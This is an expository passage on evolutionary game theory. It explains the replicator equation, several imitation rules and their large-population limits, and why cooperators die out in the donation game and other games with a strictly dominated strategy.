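# Replicator dynamics and imitation in evolutionary games: how the standard model works and when it predicts that cooperators die out

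## Games, populations and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everybody else does. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Economists, physicists and sociologists have since adopted it, often to study human behaviour, such as whether people pay into a common fund or trust a stranger with money. Its best-known tool is the replicator equation, which gives the rate at which a strategy's share (the fraction of the population that uses it) grows or shrinks. When the equation is applied to people, it is usually interpreted as describing players who notice others earning more and copy them.

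Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, found 7,758 publications on evolutionary games from 1980 to 2021, roughly a fifth of which had "cooperation" as a keyword.

### Games and payoffs

A game in this sense consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff for every player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that stands for whatever the players gain: money or satisfaction among people, offspring among animals. When two players choose from the same two strategies, four numbers describe the whole game. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses these:

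| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff from defecting | 3 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

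A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Many games have Nash equilibria without any strict dominance. In the stag hunt, another of Sandholm's examples, a hunter who goes after hare always catches one, while a stag takes two hunters to catch and is worth more to each. The better choice depends on what the partner does, so neither strategy dominates. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, and also for both to hunt stag.

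### From one reasoning player to a population

Classical game theory studies a rational player who works out what to do against other rational players. The evolutionary approach, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) describe it in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, starts instead from a population whose members each already have a strategy, like a habit. They don't have to reason about the game, or even know that there is one.

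A habit's payoff depends on how common each habit is in the population, and these shares in turn change with the payoffs. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population cooperate in Sandholm's game and that players meet at random. A cooperator's expected payoff, the average over possible co-players, is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A defector's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If only 10 per cent cooperate, the expected payoffs drop to 0.2 for cooperators and 1.2 for defectors.

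In a population, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody could earn more by switching strategies. Biologists wanted a stronger condition, and *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. When nearly everyone uses an ESS, a small group of newcomers using any other strategy earns less than the residents. Formally, newcomers must not earn more against residents than residents earn against each other. If these payoffs are equal, residents must earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against each other. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an ESS by the first comparison alone, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the defectors earn 1.

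### Three games

The donation game is the simplest form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is greater than c. A defector gives nothing but still receives b from a cooperator. The figures in brackets are for b = 2 and c = 1.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | b − c (1) | −c (−1) |
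| Defector's payoff | b (2) | 0 (0) |

Every figure in brackets is 1 less than the matching entry in Sandholm's table. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does, so defecting strictly dominates.

The linear public goods game extends the idea to groups. Each of G players either pays c into a pot or pays nothing. The pot grows by a factor r, and all G players then take equal parts of it, including those who paid nothing. If k players contribute, everybody receives rck/G, and the contributors are out of pocket by c. "Linear" means that every contribution adds the same amount, however many others there are. A contribution of c brings its own contributor back only rc/G, so when r lies between 1 and G the contributor loses by it and the group gains. With four players, c = 1 and r = 2, the payoffs are these:

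| Contributors among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor's payoff | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Defector's payoff | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The defector earns 0.5 more than the cooperator in every column. In a group of two, the game is a donation game with cost c(1 − r/2) and benefit cr/2.

In the binary trust game, one player is the investor, who may hand over money, and the other is the trustee, who may share the proceeds or keep them. Each cell gives the investor's payoff first and the trustee's second, with r between 0 and 1.

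| | Trustworthy trustee | Untrustworthy trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who invests | r, r | −1, 1 |
| Non-investor | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

*To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (2024) sets out a version for larger groups, which reduces to this table when there is one investor and one trustee. Neither investor strategy dominates, because investing earns more than not investing only when the trustee is trustworthy. A trustee who receives money earns more by keeping it (1) than by sharing it (r). But both types of trustee earn 0 when nobody invests, so being untrustworthy does not *strictly* dominate. This tie affects how the shares of each strategy change over time.

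In the public goods game, r is the factor by which the pot grows and is above 1, while in the trust game it is a payoff below 1. Its definition also varies between papers on trust. In *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (2026), an investor receives 3r from a trustworthy trustee, nothing from an untrustworthy one, and 1 for not investing, so r is the fraction of a tripled stake that the trustee returns. With those payoffs and r = 0.3, an investor earns less by investing than by not investing, even if every trustee is trustworthy. Under the payoffs in the table above, investing in a trustworthy trustee is worthwhile for any positive r.

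### The replicator equation

Number the strategies 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let xᵢ be the share of strategy i, Pᵢ the expected payoff of the players who use it, and P̄ the average payoff in the whole population. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes. On the right, xᵢ is the current share. It appears because the more people already use a strategy, the more there are to pass it on. The bracket is what users of strategy i earn minus the population average. The share grows if they earn more than average, shrinks if they earn less, and stays constant if they earn exactly the average.

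With only two strategies a single share x is enough, because the other is 1 − x. Writing out the average as xP₁ + (1 − x)P₂ turns the equation into

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂)

In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 where half the population cooperates, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 for cooperators and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for defectors, so the population average is 0.5. The cooperators' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25, and over 0.1 time units it falls from 0.5 to about 0.475. Cooperators then have an expected payoff of −0.05 and defectors 0.95, so the rate is about −0.249, and after another 0.1 time units the share is roughly 0.45. Defectors' expected payoff is always c higher than cooperators', which is why cooperators die out in the standard model.

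The population's motion depends only on differences between payoffs. Adding 1 to every payoff in the table leaves the motion unchanged, so Sandholm's prisoner's dilemma gives the same numbers at every step. Doubling every payoff makes the population follow the same path twice as fast.

The trust game has one replicator equation for investors and another for trustees. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) uses this form, comparing the payoff of investors who invest with the average for all investors, and the payoff of trustworthy trustees with the average for all trustees.

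### From animal fights to copying among people

Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that this restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price tested whether it benefits the individual by simulating 2,000 fights for each pairing of five strategies. In a population of "Hawks", which always fight dangerously, a Hawk's payoff averaged −19.5 and that of a "Mouse", which runs from danger, averaged 19.5, so all-out fighting was not stable. "Retaliator", which fights dangerously only in reply, averaged 29.0 against its own kind, and no strategy did better against it. Maynard Smith and Price called it an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), but it narrowly fails the formal test in the same article because Mouse and Retaliator both average 29.0 against themselves and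 each other.

The definition of an ESS does not cover how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, added an equation for that change. Suppose that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, and that the users of each strategy multiply at some rate. Because shares must add up to 1, a strategy's share grows at its own rate minus the population's average rate. A group that grows by 2 per cent a year therefore loses share in a population that grows by 3 per cent. Setting each strategy's growth rate equal to its payoff gives the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS is stable under the equation, given a mild technical condition, and showed by example that a stable state need not be an ESS.

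Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983, in *Replicator Dynamics*. The word "replicator" comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used it for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and exists in variants that affect the number of copies. By then the same mathematics had appeared independently in several fields. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, lists population genetics, ecology, the chemistry of self-copying molecules before life began, and animal behaviour.

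A habit that one person copies from another also fits Dawkins's description. Taylor and Jonker had already remarked in passing that individuals might "tend to switch to strategies that are doing well". Sandholm recounts that economists who took up the theory at first kept close to the genetic reading, then realised that much the same models suited people who make decisions. In *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sigmund (2011) describes successful strategies spreading through inheritance in biology and through social learning in culture. The same equation can cover both because it follows exactly from a simple copying rule, proportional imitation, in which a player copies someone whose payoff is higher, with a probability proportional to the difference.

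Applying the replicator equation to people is riskier than applying it to biological populations. If payoff means offspring, payoff determines growth almost by definition. If payoff means money, the equation holds only if people copy one another in roughly the right way, which needs to be tested. Traulsen and Glynatsi warn that people in behavioural experiments change their strategies quite differently from what such models assume.

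### What the equation takes for granted

Four assumptions sit behind it.

- The population is very large, so that shares move smoothly and luck averages out. In a group of twenty, one person is 5 per cent of the population, and a run of bad luck can remove a strategy that pays well.
- The population is well-mixed: everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, and equally likely to copy anyone else. These are separate claims about people, who may well trade with strangers and take their habits from friends. In a game with two roles, the usual equations let players copy only others in the same role.
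- No new strategies appear. A share of zero stays at zero, since xᵢ multiplies everything on the right-hand side. A population made up entirely of cooperators is therefore at rest in the donation game, even though the first defector to turn up would earn more than anyone there.
- Payoff alone drives change. Conscience and conformity play no part unless the modeller writes them into the payoffs, and it is the expected payoff that counts, not the result of one lucky meeting.

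Other equations rest on other assumptions. Hofbauer and Sigmund say they devote so much space to the replicator equation for convenience and because of its place in the subject's history.

### The order of work

A modeller first defines the game's roles, the strategies open to each role, and the payoffs. The modeller then specifies who meets whom, which turns the payoff table into expected payoffs that depend on the share of players using each strategy. Finally, the modeller specifies who copies whom, and with what probability. This copying rule produces the equation, and a different rule may produce a different one.

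The modeller then sets the rates of change to zero to find the rest points, the population states at which no share changes. A rest point is stable if the population stays close to it after a small disturbance. With one share, the modeller can check this from the sign of dx/dt on either side. With several, the usual method is to calculate the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, at the rest point. If all of them have negative real parts, small disturbances die away. *To Trust or Not to Trust* finds the rest points of its pair of equations for investors and trustees and tests their stability.

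The last step is to change the assumptions one at a time and repeat the analysis, for example with a smaller population, with copying across roles, or with a few players who try strategies at random. If cooperators die out under the original assumptions but survive when players copy only their neighbours, then the extinction depended on mixing as well as on the payoffs.

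## From copying others to the replicator equation

A copying rule specifies who observes whom, which payoffs they compare and how likely the observer is to switch strategies. Some copying rules lead exactly to the replicator equation. Others keep its rest points but change the speed or path of the population, and a few lead to a different final state. *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* (2010) points out that even for an infinite population, the replicator equation is accurate only under suitable rules for individual behaviour.

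In most models of copying, the modeller draws two players at random from a population of N at each step: a focal player, who may change strategy, and a model player, whose strategy the focal player may copy. N steps make one unit of time, so each player is the focal player on average once per unit.

### Proportional imitation

Under proportional imitation, the focal player copies a better-paid model player with a probability equal to their payoff difference divided by Δ, the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs the game allows. Otherwise, the focal player keeps the old strategy. Dividing by Δ keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

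In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, payoffs range from −1 to 2, so Δ = 3. When half the population cooperates, the expected payoff of defectors is 1 higher than that of cooperators. A cooperator who observes a defector therefore switches with probability 1/3, and a defector who observes a cooperator never switches.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Mean Dynamics*, obtain the population equation by counting the players who take up a strategy and subtracting those who leave it. The focal player uses strategy j with probability xⱼ, and the model player uses strategy i with probability xᵢ. Let [z]₊ stand for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. Then, per unit of time,

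inflow to i = Σⱼ xⱼ xᵢ [Pᵢ − Pⱼ]₊ / Δ

outflow from i = Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ [Pⱼ − Pᵢ]₊ / Δ

For any pair of strategies at most one of the two brackets differs from zero, because players only move towards the higher payoff. Subtracting one bracket from the other leaves the plain difference Pᵢ − Pⱼ, with its sign. The net change is therefore

dxᵢ/dt = (1/Δ) xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ (Pᵢ − Pⱼ) = (1/Δ) xᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)

The last step uses the facts that the shares add up to 1 and that Σⱼ xⱼPⱼ is the population's average payoff. The result is the replicator equation with every rate divided by Δ. In the donation game, when half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets a defector as model in a quarter of all draws and switches in a third of those, so the cooperators' share falls at a rate of 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.083. The replicator equation gives a rate of 0.25 for the same state, which is Δ = 3 times as high.

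These flows are averages, and only a large population follows them closely. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, proved that a large population does so when all players revise at once, in rounds. For any margin of error and any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population will stay within that margin of the equation's path with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The guarantee covers only a fixed number of rounds, and given enough time, chance can carry a finite population far from that path.

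### Average payoffs or the result of one round

So far the players have compared expected payoffs, which nobody can see directly. This assumes that they play many games against a cross-section of the population before anyone copies anyone. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) make that assumption in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*. It suits a setting where people compare something like a year's income, but often people see only how a single deal turned out.

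Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, works with single results. Each player meets one random co-player, plays one game, and then compares that one payoff with the model player's. Luck now matters. A defector who happened to meet another defector earns 0 and may well copy a cooperator who happened to meet a cooperator and earned 1. At half cooperation the four possible comparisons in the donation game are equally likely:

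| Cooperator's result | Defector's result | Who may switch | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cooperator | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | defector | 1/3 |
| −1 | 2 | cooperator | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | cooperator | 1/3 |

A cooperator who observes a defector thus switches with an average probability of (1/3 + 1 + 1/3)/4 = 5/12, and a defector who observes a cooperator switches with an average probability of 1/12. The difference is 1/3, the same as with expected payoffs.

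The match is exact in every game. Suppose a player of strategy 1 earned u and a player of strategy 2 earned v. If u is larger, the second player may switch to strategy 1, and if v is larger, the first may switch to strategy 2. In both cases, the pair's net contribution to strategy 1 is (u − v)/Δ. The average of u − v over all pairs equals the average of u minus the average of v, which is P₁ − P₂. Chance differences in payoffs average out because the rule is linear in the payoff difference.

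Fontanari's own proof of the same result is longer. It lists ten mutually exclusive ways in which a given player can end up using strategy A after one step: the player is not chosen as focal, the player observes someone of the same kind, the player observes a user of B and stays with A, and so on through the possible payoffs. Adding the ten probabilities and letting the population grow without limit gives the replicator equation. Fontanari calls the proof non-rigorous, but it also works for games in groups if the list of possible payoffs is extended.

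Players switch strategies more often when they compare single results than when they compare expected payoffs. When half the population cooperates, 0.125 of the population switches per unit of time under the first rule and 0.083 under the second. The extra switches go in both directions, so they cancel in a large population but add noise in a small one. Fontanari mentions a majority vote game in which all players have the same average payoff. In that game, players who compare averages never copy anyone, while players who compare single results keep copying each other, so the shares change only by chance.

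### Schlag's argument for the rule

Schlag arrived at proportional imitation by asking which rule a person with very little information ought to follow, so there is a reason to use it besides the convenient equation it yields.

In Schlag's model, a person chooses repeatedly among several actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, the person sees what one other person did and earned. The person knows the highest and lowest possible payoffs but not the odds, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag calls a rule "improving" if following it never lowers the person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds and whatever the others are doing. The expectation averages over all the positions in the population that the person might occupy.

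Under an improving rule, people can switch only to an action they have just seen. Any other action might always give the minimum payoff, so switching to it could lower their expected payoff. The rule must also make people more likely to switch from a worse action to a better one than the reverse, where "better" means having a higher expected payoff, which people cannot observe.

That second condition forces the rule to be linear. For example, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe action always pays 4, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so both pay 4 on average. If the probability of getting 10 were slightly higher, more people would have to switch to the risky action than away from it. If it were slightly lower, more would have to switch away, so at exactly 0.4 the two flows must balance. The net tendency to switch from an action that paid 4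 to one that paid 10, multiplied by 0.4, must therefore equal the net tendency to switch from one that paid 0 to one that paid 4, multiplied by 0.6. This makes the first tendency 1.5 times the second, which matches the ratio of the payoff differences, 6 and 4. Schlag applies the same reasoning to every set of three payoffs to prove that the net tendency to switch must be proportional to the payoff difference.

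The natural-sounding rule "imitate if better", under which people always copy anyone who did better, fails the test because it treats a gap of 4 the same as a gap of 6. Suppose the safe action always pays 4, while the risky action pays 10 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. The risky action is better on average, with an expected payoff of 4.5. Under "imitate if better", safe players who observe a risky player switch 45 per cent of the time, and risky players who observe a safe player switch 55 per cent of the time, so in the long run everybody ends up with the safe action. Under proportional imitation, the switching rates are 0.45 × 0.6 = 27 per cent and 0.55 × 0.4 = 22 per cent, so the better action spreads.

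The same thing happens when the uncertainty comes from other players. Schlag's 1994 version of *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* has a game in which one action pays 5 or 0 (5 is one of the values the example allows) and another pays 2 or 1, depending on what a player in the other role does. If 40 per cent of those players make the choice that leads to the payoffs of 5 and 2, the first action earns 2 on average and the second 1.4. But in the other 60 per cent of games, the first action pays 0 and the second pays 1. People who copy whoever did better therefore drift towards the second action, even though it pays less on average.

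Among improving rules, a steeper response to payoff differences raises expected payoffs faster. The steepest slope that keeps all probabilities at or below 1 is 1/Δ, and no improving rule does better than one with that slope in any situation. Several rules have this slope. Under one of them, people ignore the other person's payoff and copy whomever they observe with probability (highest possible payoff − own payoff)/Δ. Schlag singles out proportional imitation with slope 1/Δ because it is the only one of these rules under which people never copy someone who did worse. It is also the one under which they switch least often.

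When everyone follows one of these best rules, a large population changes according to a discrete-time version of the replicator equation. Izquierdo and colleagues confirm this for three copying rules, one based on the payoff difference, one on the other player's payoff alone, and one on the player's own payoff alone. All three give the replicator equation with the factor 1/Δ, whether players use expected payoffs or the results of single games.

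The argument supports the rule only as far as one accepts its premises, which are that the person looks one round ahead and insists on a rule that never does harm in any situation, even one that may never arise. Someone who knew a little about which situations were likely could do better with a rule that fails in others. If people could observe expected payoffs, "imitate if better" would be the best rule, and if they could observe two others instead of one, no single rule would be best in every situation. Experiments are needed to show whether people actually copy in this way.

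### Three other copying rules

The local update, which Traulsen and colleagues proposed, gives up the condition that nobody copies a worse-paid player. The focal player copies with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff − own payoff)/Δ

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the selection intensity. With w near 0 the choice is close to a coin toss. With w = 1 in the donation game at half cooperation, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 2/3, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 1/3. The difference is again 1/3. In general the coin-toss parts cancel and dx/dt = (w/Δ) x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂), the standard replicator equation. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with this rule, the gap between the simulated shares and the equation shrank in proportion to 1/N.

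In the Moran process, which comes from population genetics, each step consists of one birth and one death. One player has a single offspring, with a chance proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a random player. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, a mix of a fixed baseline and the result of the game. In a large population the shares follow

dx/dt = w x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂) / (1 − w + wP̄)

which biologists call the adjusted replicator equation. The denominator is the average fitness of the population. As long as it is positive it cannot change which strategies grow or where the population comes to rest, but it does change the speed. Change runs fast in a population that is doing badly on average and slowly in one that is doing well, as *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes.

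The difference can be large. Traulsen and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, and added c to every payoff to avoid negative payoffs. Starting from 10 per cent defectors, the standard equation takes 7.3 time units to reach 50 per cent, and the adjusted equation takes 4.3. Under the adjusted equation, defectors also speed up as they spread, because they lower the population's average payoff. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the standard equation, but adding 10 to every payoff here would slow the adjusted one to roughly a tenth of its speed.

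With one population, the adjusted equation changes the speed of every strategy by the same factor, so the population still passes through the same states. With two populations, each has its own average payoff, so their speeds can change by different factors. Traulsen and colleagues show how this can affect the outcome in a game about parental care, where males may be faithful or not and females may insist on a long courtship or not. The strategy shares circle endlessly around a mixed equilibrium under the standard equation but spiral into it under the adjusted one. The trust game also has two average payoffs, so its two populations would also have separate speed factors.

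The Fermi rule uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The focal player copies with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(model's payoff − own payoff)))

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the function from statistical physics, where 1/β would be a temperature. When β = 0 players copy at random, and when β is very large they nearly always copy the better-paid player and nearly never the worse-paid one. Subtracting the probability of the reverse switch gives, for expected payoffs and two strategies,

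dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(P₁ − P₂)/2)

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. For a payoff difference of 1 and β = 0.1, tanh gives 0.04996 and the straight line gives 0.05. For β = 1 the values are 0.46 and 0.5, and for β = 10 they are 0.9999 and 5. Under weak selection the Fermi rule therefore follows the replicator equation with a speed factor of β/2, which is half the factor for the Moran process at the same selection intensity.

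The standard equation approximates the tanh formula when β is small, which reconciles two published statements that seem to conflict. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* gives the standard equation, with the factor β/2, as the limit of the Fermi rule, while *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) states that the rule does not reproduce the standard equation.

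The effect of the approximation depends on the game. In the donation game, the payoff difference is always c, so the tanh term is constant and the cooperators' share falls along the same curve as under the replicator equation, but at a different speed. In any two-strategy game, tanh has the same sign as the payoff difference, so the rest points and their stability are the same as under the replicator equation.

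With three or more strategies, the rest points still carry over. At any state where payoffs differ, the best-paid strategy gains from every worse-paid one and loses to none, so the state cannot be at rest. But the paths can differ. Suppose three strategies have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and expected payoffs of 0, 2 and 10. The average payoff is 2.6, so the middle strategy shrinks under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, it grows, because it gains 0.5 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.38 from the worst strategy and loses 0.2 × tanh(4) ≈ 0.20 to the best, both multiplied by the middle strategy's own share. The results differ because the replicator equation counts the minority's high payoff in full, while the S-shaped Fermi curve caps its effect.

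The table compares the rules for two strategies. Claussen (2008) compares the last three rules in the same way in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*.

| Copying rule | What the focal player needs to know | Equation for a large population | What it preserves from the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | own payoff, one other player's payoff, the range Δ | x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂)/Δ | everything except a constant speed factor |
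| Local update | the same | w x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂)/Δ | everything except a constant speed factor |
| Moran process | payoffs throughout the population | w x(1 − x)(P₁ − P₂)/(1 − w + wP̄) | rest points; also the paths, if there is only one population |
| Fermi rule, expected payoffs | own payoff and one other player's payoff | x(1 − x) tanh(β(P₁ − P₂)/2) | rest points; with more than two strategies the paths can differ |

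When modelling people, the second column is often the best guide. Traulsen and colleagues object to the Moran process because it requires perfect information about the whole population. Proportional imitation and the local update require information about only one other player, though both need a known limit on payoffs. The Fermi rule needs no such limit, and its single parameter, β, can produce anything from random copying to always copying the player with the higher payoff, which helps explain its popularity in simulations. Modellers who use it have to report β and check that the result does not depend on its value.

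### Curved rules and lucky results

Applying the Fermi rule to the result of one round creates a bigger problem. In Fontanari's proof, luck averaged out because the rule was linear. With a nonlinear rule, the average response to many payoff differences is not the same as the response to the average difference, so the replicator equation no longer follows, even in an infinite population.

In the coordination game that Izquierdo and colleagues use, two players who both choose A get 1 each, two who both choose B get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If x is the share of players choosing B, the expected payoffs are 2x for B and 1 − x for A, which are equal at x = 1/3. Under the replicator equation, B therefore takes over if its share starts above 1/3 and dies out if it starts below.

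When players apply "imitate if better" to single results, an A player who observes a B player switches whenever the B player earned 2, which happens with probability x. A B player who observes an A player switches only if the B player earned 0 and the A player earned 1, which happens with probability (1 − x)². The flows balance when x = (1 − x)², or x² − 3x + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.382. A population that starts with 35 per cent B players ends up all B under the replicator equation and all A under this rule, although B has the higher expected payoff at the start.

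The Fermi rule on single results lies between the two. Working through the same comparisons gives these thresholds:

| β | close to 0 | 1 | 2 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of B above which B takes over | 0.333 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.382 |

The error is small when selection is weak, but it can determine the outcome when selection is strong. With expected payoffs, the threshold is 1/3 for every β above 0.

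In the donation game, the same distortion cannot save the cooperators. If a random cooperator and a random defector met the same type of partner, the defector is ahead by c. The other two cases are equally likely. If only the defector met a cooperator, the defector is ahead by b + c, and if only the cooperator did, the cooperator is ahead by b − c. As long as a larger payoff gap never makes copying less likely, the net flow is therefore towards defection at every mixture of the two. In this game, the cooperators' decline depends on payoffs driving the copying and on everybody meeting at random, while the shape of the curve affects only how fast they decline.

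### Copying cannot bring back a lost strategy

Under all of these rules, as in the replicator equation, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, because a player can only copy what somebody else is doing. If everyone in the stag hunt goes after hare, copying cannot produce a stag hunter. Even Schlag's best rule leads a large population only to the best of the actions that somebody was using at the start.

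The replicator equation also lets a strategy's share shrink forever without reaching zero. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the cooperators' share falls from a half to about 0.00005 after ten time units. In a real population of 1,000, that would be 0.05 cooperators, so the last one has probably switched already. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) studies a model in which three political behaviours take turns dominating. Under the equation, each can recover from any share, however small. But in the paper's simulations of 1,000 players who copy one another, one of the three typically dies out within 28 time units and returns only if some players occasionally adopt a strategy at random.

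## When cooperators die out in games with one role

Whether cooperators die out under the replicator equation depends on the sign of one quantity, the difference between the expected payoffs of cooperators and defectors. For a game with one role and two strategies, the analysis takes four steps:

1. Write the expected payoff of cooperators, P₁, and that of defectors, P₂, as functions of the cooperators' share x.
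2. Subtract one from the other to get g(x) = P₁ − P₂, so that dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x).
3. Find every x between 0 and 1 at which g(x) = 0. These values are rest points, and so are x = 0 and x = 1.
4. Read the sign of g between the rest points. Cooperators spread where g is positive and decline where it is negative.

A rest point between 0 and 1 is stable if g is positive just below it and negative just above it, because the share of cooperators then moves back after a small disturbance. All-defection (x = 0) is stable if g is negative when their share is small, and all-cooperation (x = 1) is stable if g is positive when their share is close to 1.

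### The donation game, solved

A cooperator in the donation game meets another cooperator with probability x and always pays c, so P₁ = bx − c. A defector meets a cooperator with the same probability and pays nothing, so P₂ = bx. The difference is

g(x) = −c

The benefit b drops out because cooperating does not raise a player's own chance of meeting a cooperator. If cooperators met one another more often than they would by chance, b would stay in the formula.

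The equation is now dx/dt = −c x(1 − x), and its exact solution comes from the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x). The logarithm of this ratio changes at the rate (dx/dt)/(x(1 − x)), which here equals −c at all times. Writing x₀ for the starting share gives

x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] e^(−ct)

Suppose that c = 1 and that 90 per cent of the population cooperate at the start. The ratio is then 9, and at a share of 1 per cent it is 1/99. Its logarithm has to fall by ln(9 × 99) ≈ 6.8, which takes 6.8 time units whatever the value of b. With b = 3, the payoffs along the way are these:

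| Time | Cooperators' share | Cooperators' expected payoff | Defectors' expected payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 14% | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 6.8 | 1% | −0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Proportional imitation divides every rate by the payoff range Δ, which is 4 when b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperators therefore take about 27 time units to fall from 90 to 1 per cent, which gives each player about 27 chances to update. When b = 10, Δ is 11 and the fall takes about 75 time units. A larger benefit therefore slows the decline under this copying rule but cannot reverse it.

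The population's average payoff is (b − c)x, so it falls as the cooperators' share falls. At the end of the table a defector earns 0.03, compared with the 1.70 that a cooperator earned at the start. Yet each player who switched earned more by switching at that moment. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, point out that copying better-paid players would raise the average payoff if the environment stayed fixed. In the donation game, the environment is the other players, who are switching too. At half cooperation with b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperators' share falls at a rate of 0.25 per time unit. The switchers save their cost of 1, which raises the average payoff by 0.25 per time unit. But everybody receives less when there are fewer cooperators, which lowers the average by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The average therefore falls at a rate of 0.5.

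### Why a strictly dominated strategy vanishes

We can also use the logarithm of a ratio to prove the general case, with any number of strategies. Viossat (2011) gives such a proof in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* and traces the result for the replicator equation to work by Ethan Akin in 1980.

Suppose that strategy j strictly dominates strategy i, and that both have some users at the start. In a game between two players, Pⱼ − Pᵢ is a weighted average of what j gains over i against each type of co-player. All these gains are positive, so the average can never be smaller than the smallest of them. Call the smallest gain ε. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ changes at the rate

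(Pᵢ − P̄) − (Pⱼ − P̄) = Pᵢ − Pⱼ ≤ −ε

The population average P̄ cancels, so the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt), whatever other strategies are present and however well they do. Since xⱼ cannot exceed 1, xᵢ must tend to zero. In the donation game, defecting gains exactly c against either type of co-player, so ε = c and the ratio shrinks exactly as e^(−ct).

Viossat's version of the proof also covers a strategy that is dominated by a mixture of other strategies but not by any single one. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) gives an example. Strategy A earns 1 against A or B and 4 against C. Strategy C earns 4 against A or B and 1 against C. Strategy B always earns 2. B earns more than A against A or B, and more than C against C, so neither dominates it. But an equal mixture of A and C has an average payoff of 2.5 against any strategy. Under the replicator equation,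 the logarithm of B's share minus the average of the logarithms of the other two shares falls at a constant rate of 0.5, so B dies out.

The proof requires strict dominance. If two strategies tie against some co-player, the smallest gain is zero, and the ratio may stop shrinking before the worse strategy dies out. Such a tie occurs in the trust game, where trustworthy and untrustworthy trustees earn the same when nobody invests. The proof also assumes continuous time. Viossat explains that if the whole population updates in rounds, a strategy dominated only by a mixture of strategies can survive, although one strictly dominated by a single rival still dies out.

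### Why a different copying rule does not save cooperators

Proportional imitation is one of many ways to copy, and people may well respond to payoff differences along a different curve. When there are only two strategies and one strictly dominates the other, the shape of the curve does not affect which one spreads.

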